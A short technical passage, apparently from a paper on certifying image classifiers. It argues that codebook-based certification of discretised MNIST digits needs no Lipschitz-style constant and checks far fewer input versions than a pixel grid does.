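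Certification with a codebook does not require L, because there are no gaps between points to cover, and only pixels that can change increase the number of versions to check. The median MNIST digit has 2⁴⁷ discretised versions, whereas even a grid with only two values per pixel has 2⁷⁸⁴ points.
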